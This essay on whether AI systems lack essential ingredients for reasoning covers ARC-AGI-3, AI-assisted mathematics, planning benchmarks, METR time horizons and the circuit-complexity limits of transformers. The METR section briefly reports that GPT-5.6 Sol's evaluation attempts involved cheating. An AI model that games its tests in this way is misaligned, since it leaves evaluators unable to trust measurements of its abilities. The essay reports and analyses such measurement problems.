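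Astra's efficiency is harder to dismiss. With its reasoning kept, it used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even after AI systems could finish the games. The measure leaves out thinking, however, and Astra's thinking was expensive. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while human testers were paid about $13 for each game they attempted. ARC Prize also points out that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life, and it doesn't claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence. Still, Chollet argued that the ingredient AI lacked was efficient learning of unfamiliar tasks, and a language model now beats the typical person on his foundation's test of it.

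### Open problems in mathematics

Because people designed the ARC games, someone could still suspect that a model had been trained on similar ones. Unsolved problems in mathematics are a cleaner test, since there are no known solutions to train on.

At the start of 2026 the sceptics had a good case here too. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that models had not really succeeded at problems that require creativity. In his field, algebraic geometry, he found they mostly looked for something similar in the literature and added one or two steps.

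In the rest of the year, by contrast, AI systems solved or helped solve four long-standing mathematical problems. In May an AI system disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI mentions in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem from the 1970s about networks of points and lines. According to Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), an OpenAI system took 88 hours in the autumn to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the equations that govern fluid flow. Then Levent Alpöge, a mathematician working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about the distribution of prime numbers.

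These results refute the idea that AI only recombines what it has read if "recombining" means producing close variants of solved problems, because generations of experts who knew the same literature had failed to find these solutions. The idea may well be true if recombining means putting known ideas together in long and unexpected chains, but that also describes much of human mathematics. Litt suggested that inventing a new technique might amount to combining a hundred different things in some way. He also thought the biggest obstacle was that models couldn't work on anything for six months, which is more a limit on how long they can work than on what kind of work they can do.

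Patel concedes that progress has been greater in parts of mathematics where a computer can check the answer, such as finding counterexamples. The Riemann proof involved a human expert, so it doesn't show what a model would have done alone. But anyone who predicted in January that there would be no major theorems, because networks can't go beyond their training data, would have been badly wrong by December.

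### Ord's reply

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts that AI is automating proof but denies that proof is the deepest part of mathematics. In August 2026, before the Millennium problem was solved, he wrote in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that two harder activities remain: asking the right questions and opening new fields.

His argument about questions starts from how many there are. More mathematical statements would fit on a single line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would still never reach the unit distance problem by working through the list. Mathematicians must therefore have some way to find good questions without considering the bad ones. Ord also measures a question's worth in bits. A theorem consists of a yes-or-no question plus its answer, and the answer takes at most one bit,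 so

$$\text{bits in the question} = \text{bits in the theorem} - 1.$$

By this measure, nearly all the information in a theorem was already there when somebody asked the question.

New fields matter even more to Ord because they make new kinds of question possible. Before the seventeenth century, nobody could state a problem about probabilities precisely. He thinks someone could have explained the basic ideas of curved, fractal and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon by drawing in the sand, yet nobody had them for another two thousand years. He sees very little evidence that AI can create new fields like these, though he doesn't say it never will.

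The lack of quick feedback is a better reason to doubt that AI can learn to ask good questions than the sheer number of possible questions. The number of possible proofs also grows rapidly with length, and AI systems have learned to find good ones without trying them all. But developers can reward a model automatically for correct proofs, and nobody can score a question that way. In Patel's interview *Grant Sanderson*, the mathematics educator describes how long it can take to find out whether a question was good. In the eighteenth century, Joseph-Louis Lagrange began to study equations by asking what happens when you swap the variables in certain expressions. This solved nothing at the time. Évariste Galois later turned the approach into what became group theory, but his papers were rejected and he died young. Mathematicians took around a century to settle on the value of the idea, which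 is too long a delay for a reward in reinforcement learning.

Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without this ability, and that much valuable work, including most AI research, consists of solving problems that someone has already defined. He is right as far as agency is concerned, since very few people have ever opened a field of mathematics, and nobody takes that as proof that the rest can't plan or cope with the unfamiliar. Ord's point bears on the narrower forecast of how long people will keep choosing the problems. ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, is supposed to test whether AI can come up with new ideas, so it may provide some evidence.

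### Does writing code vindicate the symbolic view?

Marcus and others have long recommended hybrids that join neural networks to explicit symbols, and many of the best current systems look much like that. Zeng and colleagues had models write the rules of each ARC-AGI-3 game as a program, check the program's predictions against what had happened, and use it to plan. On the public games, which are easier than the private ones, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3 to 95.4 per cent with no change to its weights. For any game that scored below 80, they reran it with more reasoning and kept the better result. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that write and test programs for the grid puzzles, and that keep files of confirmed and rejected rules for the games. Frieder attributes their high ranking to many separate choices, including how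 the model was trained, and warns against crediting any single one.

Symbolic systems without a neural network do much worse. Case and Danger built one that searches for short programs that explain the examples. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time on each. That is impressive for so little computation, and combining it with the previous year's winning network gave 31.53 per cent, but both figures are far below the current 91.25. A small network can also make some progress without language or hand-written rules. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained one from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card.

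So Marcus was right that explicit rules help a system deal with new cases, but much less right about where the rules have to come from. In the successful systems, a trained network writes the rules, detects when they fail and revises them. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra run code. Astra started the maze game with a program for finding routes, added one for combat when it met the guards and another for the patrols, and then wrote a fourth to compare its predictions with the screen. When it couldn't run code, it wrote notes in a shorthand it had invented itself, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2".

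A follower of Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that a network that writes rules and applies them has become a symbolic machine. That may be fair, but it means networks can acquire the missing ingredient by training, which removes this reason to expect them to stall.

Their point about guarantees still matters in practice. A correct program applies its rule every time, while a network may apply the same rule correctly in ninety-nine cases and miss the hundredth. Networks also still infer the wrong rule. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, one common failure was that a model correctly identified what an action did but drew the wrong conclusion about how the whole game worked. Later models do this less, and a game soon exposes the mistake. An agent negotiating a contract or reorganising a department may not discover its mistake for months, and it can't write a program to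 check. Failures to generalise are most likely to persist in unfamiliar work of that kind.

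## The argument that language models cannot plan

Planning means working out in advance a series of actions that leads from the present situation to the one you want. From 2022, a group led by Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argued that language models can't do this. In the group's view, a model recalls text that resembles a plan but doesn't work out whether each action will be possible when it is reached. Unlike most arguments that AI lacks an essential ingredient, this one came with a test that a computer could mark.

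### A small planning problem

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) took many of its problems from Blocksworld, a standard exercise in which one hand moves coloured blocks on a table. In one example, a red block sits on a blue one, a yellow block sits on an orange one, and the goal is to put the orange block on the red one.

A formal planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a list of possible actions. A state is a set of facts, such as "the orange block is on the table". Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before the hand can do it, and effects, which are the facts it deletes and adds. If the preconditions of action $a$ are all true in state $s$, the next state is

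$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a).$$

To pick up the orange block, for example, the hand must be empty and the block must be on the table with nothing on top of it. The action deletes those three facts and adds the fact that the hand is holding the orange block. At the start the yellow block is in the way, so the shortest plan has four actions:

1. Take the yellow block off the orange one.
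2. Put the yellow block on the table.
3. Pick up the orange block.
4. Put the orange block on the red one.

A checking program can update the facts after each action and confirm that the plan works. GPT-4 solved this problem, but it also took the red block off the blue one, which added two unnecessary actions.

A model might succeed here because it has read a lot about stacking things, so the researchers also wrote versions with different names. In one, "pick up" became "attack", "put down" became "succumb", and a block on top of another "craves" it. In another, every name was a random string of letters and numbers. The preconditions and effects stayed the same, so an ordinary planning program treats all the versions as one problem. A model can no longer rely on what it knows about blocks and has to reason from the stated rules.

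A low score on the renamed problems is harder to interpret than a high one. People also find abstract rules harder than familiar objects, and the group compared models with people only on ordinary blocks. So a drop shows that a model was using background knowledge, but it doesn't show that the model wasn't reasoning at all. A high score with random names is strong evidence of reasoning, because knowing about blocks doesn't help.

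### From GPT-3 to o1

The first results were very poor. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, early in 2023, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues reported that only about 3 per cent of the plans from two versions of GPT-3 and an open model called BLOOM worked. People did substantially better. In a later version of the study, GPT-4 averaged about 12 per cent across several kinds of problem. Even after further training on solved Blocksworld problems, GPT-3 solved only about 20 per cent of new ones.

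They explained this by dividing planning into two jobs. The first is knowing which actions are available and what each one does. The second is ordering them so that each action makes the next one possible and none undoes earlier work. They thought language models were good at the first job and very bad at the second. A model's wedding plan can look impressive because the order hardly matters, or because the reader overlooks steps that wouldn't work. The group therefore recommended pairing a model with a program that checks its plans and reports any mistakes back to the model.

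In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested it within a week. They compared it with Fast Downward, a classical planning program that searches systematically through possible states. The table gives the share of 600 small Blocksworld problems that each system solved, alongside GPT-4's earlier results.

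| System | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random names | Average time with ordinary names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.3% | 4.3% | 2% | not given |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% | 40 seconds |
| Fast Downward | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.27 seconds |

None of the models without this kind of training had reached even 5 per cent with misleading names. But on 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 actions, o1-preview solved only 23.6 per cent, even with ordinary names. When given 100 problems with impossible goals, it recognised 27 as impossible and offered a complete plan for 54. Running o1-preview on a hundred problems cost about $42, whereas running Fast Downward on a personal computer cost almost nothing.

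The group was right about the models it tested in 2022 and 2023, and it promptly acknowledged the improvement. It suggested that o1 was a fundamentally different kind of system, a "large reasoning model", but as far as anyone outside OpenAI could tell, o1 differed mostly in its training and the length of its chain of thought. If earlier models lacked an ingredient for planning, developers could apparently supply much of it without replacing the language model.

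### Language models against classical planners

The results for o1-preview left open whether models could handle anything longer than a small puzzle. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in all. The domains include running a lift, making sandwiches for children with allergies, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid.

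PlanBench's Blocksworld problems had at most five blocks and needed at most 16 actions. The new problems had up to 477 blocks, and some plans had more than 1,000 actions. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and a program called VAL checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers ran three classical planners for up to 30 minutes each per problem. DecStar and Scorpion Maidu had each won a track of the 2023 competition, and LAMA is an older standard.

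| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the best planner when the problems used ordinary names and came within three problems of it when the names were random. OpenAI's models went from solving nothing to matching LAMA in about two and a half years. Newer models are now available, so these figures probably underestimate what language models can do.

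Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall lead depends on the choice of domains. It beat Scorpion Maidu in four domains and lost in the other four. Most of its advantage came from the sandwich problems and from Spanner, in which a worker collects tools to tighten nuts. Corrêa and colleagues note that models do especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats. Without those two domains, Scorpion Maidu would have led by 181 to 156. The two seem about equally good overall, with different strengths.

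Gemini's chain of thought shows that, even with random names, it regularly recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone, for example by noticing that a set of rules described pushing boxes around a grid. It might then have drawn on training data about them. In those four domains, it solved 97 problems with random names and 104 with ordinary ones. In the four it never recognised, it solved 134 with random names and 141 with ordinary ones. The drop was seven problems in both groups, so recognition explains little of Gemini's success.

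In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from scratch. This always works, and the test accepted any valid plan, but it wastes moves. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, and classical planners are still clearly better at it. A language model also can't guarantee that its plan is valid or that it will find one whenever one exists. DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory, while the classical planners ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically finished in seconds. These limitations are good reasons for a delivery company to keep its planning software, but they aren't evidence that language models can't plan.

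### LeCun's argument from accumulating errors

Yann LeCun has a more general reason for expecting long plans to fail. In talks from 2023 onwards, he argued that a language model has some chance $e$ of going wrong each time it produces a token. If one wrong token is enough to spoil the answer, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-e)^n.$$

If each token has a 1 per cent chance of making the answer wrong ($e = 0.01$), an answer of 100 tokens has about a 37 per cent chance of being right, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. At 500 tokens the chance is below 1 per cent. LeCun concluded that this flaw is part of how such models generate text and that only a major redesign could remove it.

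The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on two assumptions. One is that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. In practice many steps are trivial and a few are hard, so the number of hard steps matters more than the total length. (Dependence can also make things worse, as when a model builds on an early mistake.)

The other assumption is that nothing ever corrects an error. But GPT-4's detour with the red block cost two moves and the plan still worked. A reasoning model can also notice a mistake in its chain of thought and fix it before answering, and an agent can run a program, read the error message and try again. Suppose the system catches and repairs a share $c$ of its errors. The formula then becomes

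$$P(\text{success}) = \big(1-e(1-c)\big)^n.$$

With the same 1 per cent error rate and 500 steps, catching 90 per cent of errors raises the chance of success from under 1 per cent to about 61 per cent, and catching 99 per cent raises it to about 95 per cent.

One of the valid plans that GPT-5 wrote for Corrêa and colleagues had 1,729 actions. If each action had carried an independent 1 per cent risk of an uncorrected error, the chance of a valid plan that long would have been about one in 35 million. A 50 per cent chance would require an error rate of about one in 2,500 actions. GPT-5 must have made far fewer errors than in LeCun's example, or corrected nearly all of them before it answered.

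His argument still applies to mistakes that nobody notices or that nobody can undo. In Sokoban, the player can push a box into a corner but can't pull it out again. Similarly, an agent can't undo deleting the only copy of a database or sending a confidential file to the wrong person. For such actions, either the error rate needs to be extremely low or somebody needs to check before the agent acts.

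### Apple's "Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which seemed to show the collapse that LeCun's formula predicts. They tested reasoning models of the time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four puzzles that they could make gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023.

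On easy puzzles, the reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones. They did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but beyond a certain puzzle size both kinds of model failed completely. Close to that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Lawsen pointed out that the researchers had marked models down for failing to solve some puzzles that have no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river under certain restrictions, and six or more pairs cannot do so with a boat that holds three people. Lawsen also argued that models had stopped listing moves in Tower of Hanoi because the lists were too long. When asked instead for a short program that would print the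 moves for 15 disks, several models wrote one correctly.

Lawsen later explained that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes. Its objection about impossible puzzles is sound, but its objection about length explains only part of the results, since the 255 moves needed for eight disks fit easily within the models' output limits. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When they used only solvable versions of River Crossing, models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. In the Tower of Hanoi, models still began to fail at around eight disks, even when allowed to list a few moves at a time.

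Apple found a real weakness, but mainly in carrying out a long procedure without a mistake. The Tower of Hanoi has a simple, well-known method, and the models failed even when the prompt supplied it. A model can avoid the weakness by writing a program, as a person would if they had to list a thousand moves.

Splitting up the work is another solution. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had a small language model solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model produced only one move, and the software repeated the call until one answer was far enough ahead of the others in votes. This shows that a system can complete a million steps without an error even if one of its components sometimes makes mistakes, though it wasn't planning, because the researchers supplied the method.

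### How long a task can an agent finish?

Block towers and disk puzzles come with all their rules. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures agents on work that is closer to a job. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time $t$:

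$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the "50 per cent time horizon", the length of task at which the agent should succeed half the time, and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

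*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, estimated o3's horizon at about 110 minutes and found that the longest horizon of any model had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. It attributes the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. LeCun's formula excludes both kinds of improvement because it assumes that the error rate is fixed and that errors are never corrected.

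GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, provides more evidence against the formula. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If every step carried the same independent risk, its results would have varied between attempts on nearly all of them. Toby Ord observed in 2025 that a constant risk of failure for each minute of human time fits METR's averages fairly well. GPT-5's results are compatible with that fit, since averaging over easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. But they mean that success depends greatly on what a task involves, as well as how long it takes.

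Horizons then grew faster than even some people close to the work expected. In January, Cotra guessed that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provided an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

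The figures are very uncertain. For Opus 4.6, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that only 5 of the 228 tasks in the earlier set took people 16 hours or more, so METR had few tasks that could distinguish one strong model from another. Cheating added to the uncertainty. In June, METR estimated a horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol of about 11 hours if it counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 if it left them out, and more than 270 if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these estimates reliable.

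The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible systematic errors in these times could lengthen or shorten the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

The time a task takes humans also isn't a uniform measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally hard for AI systems, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. That makes the early growth less impressive, but the leading models passed 30 minutes some time ago, so it doesn't explain the growth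 since.

### Work that a computer cannot mark

METR's original tasks are much tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check, and they require no knowledge of a company's history or of what a colleague said last month. METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelance contractor, since someone who knew the project might be much faster. It also found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole.

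The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of these tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Employers find a similar gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own work and none met the standard it expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the METR-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam inferred those estimates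 from the models' scores on other benchmarks, so the ratios are rough. But even if they are several times too high, a horizon of a week on METR's tasks doesn't mean that an agent can be relied on to finish a week of ordinary work.

Kambhampati's group thought models knew plenty about the world but couldn't put actions in the right order. Current models can order hundreds of actions towards a precisely stated goal. They do badly when they also have to decide what a good result would be, as in designing a useful test, but this is a different weakness from the one the group described and doesn't prove its argument right. A lack of quick feedback during training may explain much of it, as with asking good questions in mathematics.

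Researchers could test the two explanations by giving agents the same messy projects twice, the second time with an expert's detailed description of a good result. If the agents then did nearly as well as on METR's tidier tasks, their main problem would be judging what to aim for. If they still failed at about the same rate, the sceptics would have good evidence that success on formal problems doesn't carry over to planning in ordinary work.

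## The argument that transformers need recurrence

Checking a long plan requires tracking how each action changes the situation. Some researchers think transformers are badly suited to this because they lack recurrence, which means feeding a system's internal state back into itself so that each step of computation builds on the last. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) gives the intuition that some problems have to be worked through in order, which a network without recurrent connections cannot do. Unlike the other missing-ingredient arguments, this one rests on theorems, so we can state exactly what the lack of recurrence rules out.

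### What one pass can compute

A recurrent network reads a text one piece at a time, updating a running summary after each. A transformer processes all the pieces at once, layer by layer. This makes training much faster, because chips can work on thousands of pieces in parallel. But however long the text is, a single pass has only as many successive steps as the network has layers, perhaps 32 in a small language model and 80 in a larger one.

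Computer scientists describe this limit with circuits. A circuit is a set of simple gates wired in one direction from input to output, and its depth is the length of the longest path through it. In the class called TC⁰, the depth stays the same as the input gets longer, and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The gates are NOT, AND, OR and "majority", which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. All except NOT can take any number of inputs. Roughly speaking, TC⁰ contains the problems that a large enough team could solve in a fixed number of rounds, with everyone working at the same time.

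The central theorem, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) summarise it in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, is that a transformer with a fixed number of layers that writes no intermediate text can solve only problems in TC⁰. The theorem assumes that the transformer's internal numbers have on the order of $\log n$ bits for an input of length $n$. The proof replaces each part of each layer with a small circuit and joins the circuits together. Since the number of layers is fixed, the combined circuit also has a fixed depth.

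### Five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row. Someone shuffles them $n$ times, and each shuffle can rearrange them in any way. A person can work out where cup A ends up by remembering the current arrangement, which is one of only $5! = 120$. A one-layer recurrent network can do the same for any $n$.

For a fixed-depth transformer, this is probably impossible once $n$ is large enough. The argument uses a second class, NC¹, whose circuits may get deeper in proportion to $\log n$ but whose gates take at most two inputs. David Barrington proved in 1989 that the five-cup problem is "complete" for NC¹. As *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains, this means that any other problem in the class can be converted into one about rearranging five objects. If TC⁰ circuits could track the cups for every $n$, they could therefore solve everything in NC¹, and the two classes would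 be the same. So

$$\mathsf{TC}^0 \neq \mathsf{NC}^1 \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{no fixed-depth transformer can track five cups for every } n.$$

Most specialists believe that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that TC⁰ might even contain every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. One version of the result doesn't require assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. If a transformer's numbers use a fixed number of bits regardless of input length, as the 16-bit and 32-bit numbers in real models do, it can solve only problems in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the majority gates. The five-cup problem is provably outside AC⁰.

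The argument fails with four cups. Any series of four-cup shuffles can be broken into a few stages, and the order of the moves within each stage doesn't matter. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) cites the theorem that all problems of this "solvable" kind are in TC⁰. Five is the smallest number of cups for which no such breakdown exists.

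The same difficulty arises in more useful tasks. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) showed that following the values of variables in a program that keeps swapping them is just as hard. So is following a chess game if each move gives only the starting and finishing squares, though ordinary notation, which also names the piece, may make it easier.

### Three ways round the limit

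The theorem concerns a single pass through a network of fixed depth. One way round it is to write down the arrangement after every shuffle:

| Step | Shuffle | Arrangement the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | A B C D E |
| 1 | Swap places 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 | Swap places 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| 3 | Swap places 2 and 4 | C D E B A |

The model needs only the row above and the third shuffle to write the last row, and a few layers are enough to do this. Cup A ends up in place 5. The model can repeat this step for any number of shuffles because each row takes the same amount of work.

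Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a general version in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. With $T$ written steps, a fixed-depth transformer can compute anything that a circuit with $T$ gates can, even if the transformer's numbers have a fixed number of bits. For the cups, a chain of thought with length proportional to $n$ is enough. One with length proportional to $\log n$ adds little and is not enough, because the transformer stays within TC⁰.

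Writing takes time because each step has to wait for the one before, and the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length. Running many copies at once doesn't help much. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) studied the problem of finding which of two points in a network is connected to a third. Under an unproved assumption similar to the one above, they showed that one long chain of thought can solve this problem, while a majority vote among many chains of a fixed short length does hardly better than guessing unless the number of chains grows faster than any power of the network's size.

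A second way is to add layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, used the fact that any two shuffles in a row are equivalent to a single shuffle. The first few layers combine the shuffles in pairs, the next few combine the pairs into fours, and so on. For $n$ shuffles this takes

$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5 \text{ layers},$$

so doubling the number of shuffles costs only four more layers. The drawback is that each network has a maximum length, and going beyond it means building and training a deeper one.

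Looping removes that drawback by running the same layers repeatedly. In Merrill and Sabharwal's design, a block of eight layers runs $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ times, followed by nine final layers, and one set of weights works for every input length. But the design has to run about twice as many layers, counting repeats, and the number of loops must grow with input length.

| Method | 1,000 shuffles | 1,000,000 shuffles |
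|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
| Deeper network | 45 layers | 85 layers |
| Looped network | 17 layers, with loops making 89 | 17 layers, with loops making 169 |

The formula for deeper networks implies that 32 layers are enough to track 64 shuffles, and 80 layers are enough for 262,144. A large language model could therefore, in principle, track the cups in one pass for longer than most tasks would require.

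Merrill and Sabharwal tested whether training finds such a solution. They trained transformers on a close relative of the cup problem and measured how many shuffles each could track with at least 95 per cent accuracy. A 24-layer network could track about 300 shuffles, according to the trend they found. Doubling the number of shuffles took roughly five extra layers, close to the four that the theory requires. Doubling the network's width added only about seven shuffles.

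A model that can't compute an answer exactly may still come close. In *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models*, Heo, Ngotiaoco and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified family of models that process a whole sequence in parallel. They found that over a short stretch, the error with $k$ layers is at most on the order of $\epsilon^{2^k}$, where $\epsilon$ is a number below 1 that measures how much the state changes. If $\epsilon$ is one half, this bound is about 1/4 with one layer and 1/256 with three. Small errors can still add up over a long sequence.

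### The case for a persistent internal state

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu at Google DeepMind make the strongest recent case for recurrence in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026). They accept that chain of thought gets round the limit but consider it a poor substitute for an internal state that persists from one word to the next.

Updating a state means computing $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $s_t$ is the state after the $t$-th input $x_t$. Each layer of a transformer receives information only from the layers below it. A new state that depends on the old one must therefore be computed in a higher layer, so each update moves the state up until no layers are left. Problems can start well before that, because lower layers can't use anything computed in higher ones.

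In one example from Mozer and colleagues, a man called Fred takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended footwear for a river bank, then said Fred was highly likely to find a cash machine there. Earlier research on a smaller model had traced such mistakes to the network settling on the river meaning only in its upper layers, while the lower layers processed the next words with the meaning still undecided. Mozer and colleagues acknowledge that newer models make this mistake much less often.

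A model could avoid the mistake by writing "this is a river bank" in its chain of thought. Mozer and colleagues call this a "cop out" for inferences that people make without noticing. Someone reading a novel doesn't have to keep reminding herself how two characters are related. A model that wrote down every small fact like this would waste computation and fill its context window.

How much this matters depends on the size of the state. An arrangement of five cups takes less than seven bits to record ($\log_2 120 \approx 6.9$), so it is easy to write down. Recording what each of six people in a meeting wants and believes takes far more, and that information changes with every remark and is partly hard to put into words. An internal state would probably be a real advantage there. But this is an argument about efficiency, and it doesn't show that any task is impossible for a transformer with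 enough written steps.

Another of their examples fits the diagnosis less well. They asked Gemini 3 Thinking to pick a number between 1 and 100 and answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". It picked 42 in its chain of thought, but when the user guessed 42, it replied "lower". This shows that a model may not use what it has written down. The number was in the text, available even to the lowest layer, so a lack of recurrence can't be the whole explanation.

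Mozer and colleagues also explain why transformers do so well without recurrence. A recurrent network has to select what to store as it reads, whereas a transformer can look back at the original text for what it needs. A transformer can also keep separate parts of a state in separate places, so if two people are moving around a house, it can update each person's location independently.

### Recurrent designs that cannot track state

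Many designs that their developers call recurrent have the same limit as a transformer. In a looped transformer, the state moves up through the layers with every update, so a long enough series of updates needs more loops than a fixed number can provide. Merrill and Sabharwal's method needs few loops because any two shuffles can be combined into a single shuffle. Mozer and colleagues point out that many changes in the world don't combine so easily.

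State-space models, which some researchers have proposed as a successor to the transformer, look more promising. They update an internal state $h$ with each input $x_i$:

$$h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i x_i$$

Here $A_i$ and $B_i$ are matrices. Yet Merrill and colleagues proved that two well-known versions, S4 and Mamba, can solve only problems in TC⁰. In Mamba, $A_i$ is diagonal, and diagonal matrices give the same product in any order. But the order of shuffles matters. Swapping places 1 and 3 and then 3 and 5 turns A B C D E into C B E D A, while reversing the order of the swaps gives E B A D C.

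Merrill and colleagues also found a remedy. When they let the input determine the whole matrix $A_i$, a single layer learned their version of the cup problem. A newer design, Gated DeltaNet, achieves something similar with a matrix of the form

$$A = I - \beta k k^\top,$$

where $I$ is the matrix that changes nothing, and the input determines the vector $k$ and the number $\beta$. If $\beta = 2$ and $k = (1, 0, -1, 0, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, multiplying by $A$ swaps places 1 and 3 exactly. Versions that keep $\beta$ at or below 1 can't do this. When $\beta$ can reach 2, the design can in theory track any system with a finite number of states, and developers can still train it in parallel.

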